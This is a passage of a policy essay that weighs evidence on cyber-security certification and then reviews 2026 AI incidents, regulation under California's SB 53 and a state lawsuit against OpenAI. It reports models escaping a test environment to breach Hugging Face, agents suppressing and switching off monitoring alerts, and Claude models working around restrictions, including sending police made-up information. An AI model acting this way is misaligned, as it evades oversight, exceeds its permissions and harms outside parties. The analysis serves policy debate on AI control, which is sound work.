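Suppose there are 1,000 firms and the certificate has no effect on claims. Of these firms, 200 are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, and 800 are careless and have a 5% chance. If 150 of the careful firms and 50 of the careless ones get certified, the 200 certified firms will make about four claims a year, a rate of 2%. The 800 uncertified firms will make about 38, a rate of 4.75%. The certified firms' claim rate is 58% lower only because careful firms were more likely to get certified.

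Selection of this kind would have to be extreme to explain the whole 92%. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless ones would have to be 12.5 times as likely to make a claim. So the controls probably prevent some incidents, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Small British firms can get a basic insurance policy with their certificate, so certified firms may be smaller and hold a different kind of cover. Claims data also leave out incidents that firms failed to notice or decided to pay for themselves.

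Evidence on how the controls work makes it more plausible that they have a real effect. Researchers at Lancaster University examined a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with readily available tools, and found that the controls would stop or limit attacks on the great majority. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about 12 security controls with their incident history in 2023. Software that automatically applies secure settings had the strongest link with fewer incidents. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped mainly when firms applied it everywhere, so partial adherence may give little protection.

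A randomised trial would show how much the certificate itself contributes. Researchers could offer free certification to a random half of the firms that want it and compare the two groups a year later. If 4% of firms normally make a claim each year and certification cuts that to 2%, the trial would need about 1,140 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for ordinary firms but impossible for developers of advanced AI models, because there are only a few dozen of them at most.

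The British results for Cyber Essentials apply only partly to AI. The scheme has clear requirements, such as installing critical updates within 14 days, and it mainly stops attackers who try the same known methods on many firms. A retailer that gives its AI assistant only the permissions it needs and enforces refund limits in ordinary code is using similar safeguards and can expect a similar benefit. Refusal training is different because an attacker can reword a request until it works, and the developer may have no update that fixes the weakness. A certificate for having carried out a risk assessment is even less like the scheme's five controls, and the British results provide almost no evidence about its effect.

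### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model that it didn't intend to release. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private source code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

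The isolated environment failed as a safeguard, and OpenAI had earlier evidence that it was weak. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report from the company's account of 26 August that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. The intrusion came more than six weeks after that discovery. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

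Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Hugging Face alerted the other. Avcioglu writes that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the intrusion ended, so both its containment and its monitoring had failed.

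*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the event fell short of the threshold for reporting an incident under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 does already require large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out. OpenAI therefore had to consider this kind of danger in advance, but SB 53 did not require it to report this case.

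On 22 August, four days before its full account of the intrusion, OpenAI asked for the law to be widened. It proposed monitoring for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Engadget called the request a "surprising 180" because OpenAI had previously opposed legislation. Diario TI describes a milder change of emphasis, since the company's August 2025 letter to the governor asked for state rules to match federal ones and didn't mention SB 53.

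OpenAI's wording fits the Hugging Face case closely, perhaps too closely. It would add a duty to monitor, which would help only if someone acted on the alerts. An internal team had already noticed the problem in May. A duty to report any unauthorised access to someone else's systems would do more, because the state could then ask what the company had done about it. The main objection to a low threshold is that it would produce too many reports, but OpenAI has told the state of just over 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, few enough for a state agency to read.

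### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had no AI law to rely on, so he based his November suit against OpenAI on general law, as the tribunal did in its ruling against Air Canada.

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet tested them without their safeguards in an environment with known flaws. It says hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that they were already escaping. It also alleges intrusions into other systems, including databases of widely used code, a foreign government's health records and OpenAI's critical systems. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

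Much of the case concerns whether OpenAI followed its own policies. The state argues that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that these statements were misleading because the company broke those policies. SB 53 contained no rule against what happened at Hugging Face, but a law on unfair business practices can hold a company to what it has told its customers. If the state wins on this argument, companies will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer.

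OpenAI calls the July intrusion a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and moved its tests into more isolated environments. Its spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had got into three outside organisations' systems. But it does more to counter the view that OpenAI was uniquely reckless than the claim that the attack was foreseeable, which rests mainly on what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

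Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents, so the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may not have harmed anyone.

The penalties the state seeks are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 at $2,500 per violation. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher sum. The requests for court orders and for the surrender of profits matter more. But an order would bind only OpenAI, unlike a wider law covering every large developer.

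The case is at its earliest stage, and no court had ruled on any of the claims by 17 November. In the latest news of the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta described the new suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. Apart from what OpenAI has admitted, the claims in the complaint remain allegations.

### Unintended actions on real websites

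On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and in the company's own use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of these actions took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public website to send the Philadelphia police made-up information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called Anthropic's delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable.

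No rule clearly covers this event. The model didn't break into anything, expose any secrets or cause a catastrophe, so the event falls outside both SB 53's reporting duty and the amendment OpenAI proposed. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and may have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model under SB 53. The three US agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident comes closer, but each firm would have to decide whether a tip caught by a spam filter was significant.

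If lawmakers write a new rule after each incident, each rule will tend to cover only the kind of incident that prompted it. OpenAI's amendment covers a break-in, and a rule modelled on Philadelphia would cover false reports to the police, but neither would cover an agent that placed a thousand orders with the furniture retailer during a test. A requirement limiting access would cover all three. ETSI's standard already says that a system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and an evaluation that can run on copies of websites doesn't need access to the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their models' internet access after these events. An assessor could have checked for that restriction beforehand without knowing what the models might do.
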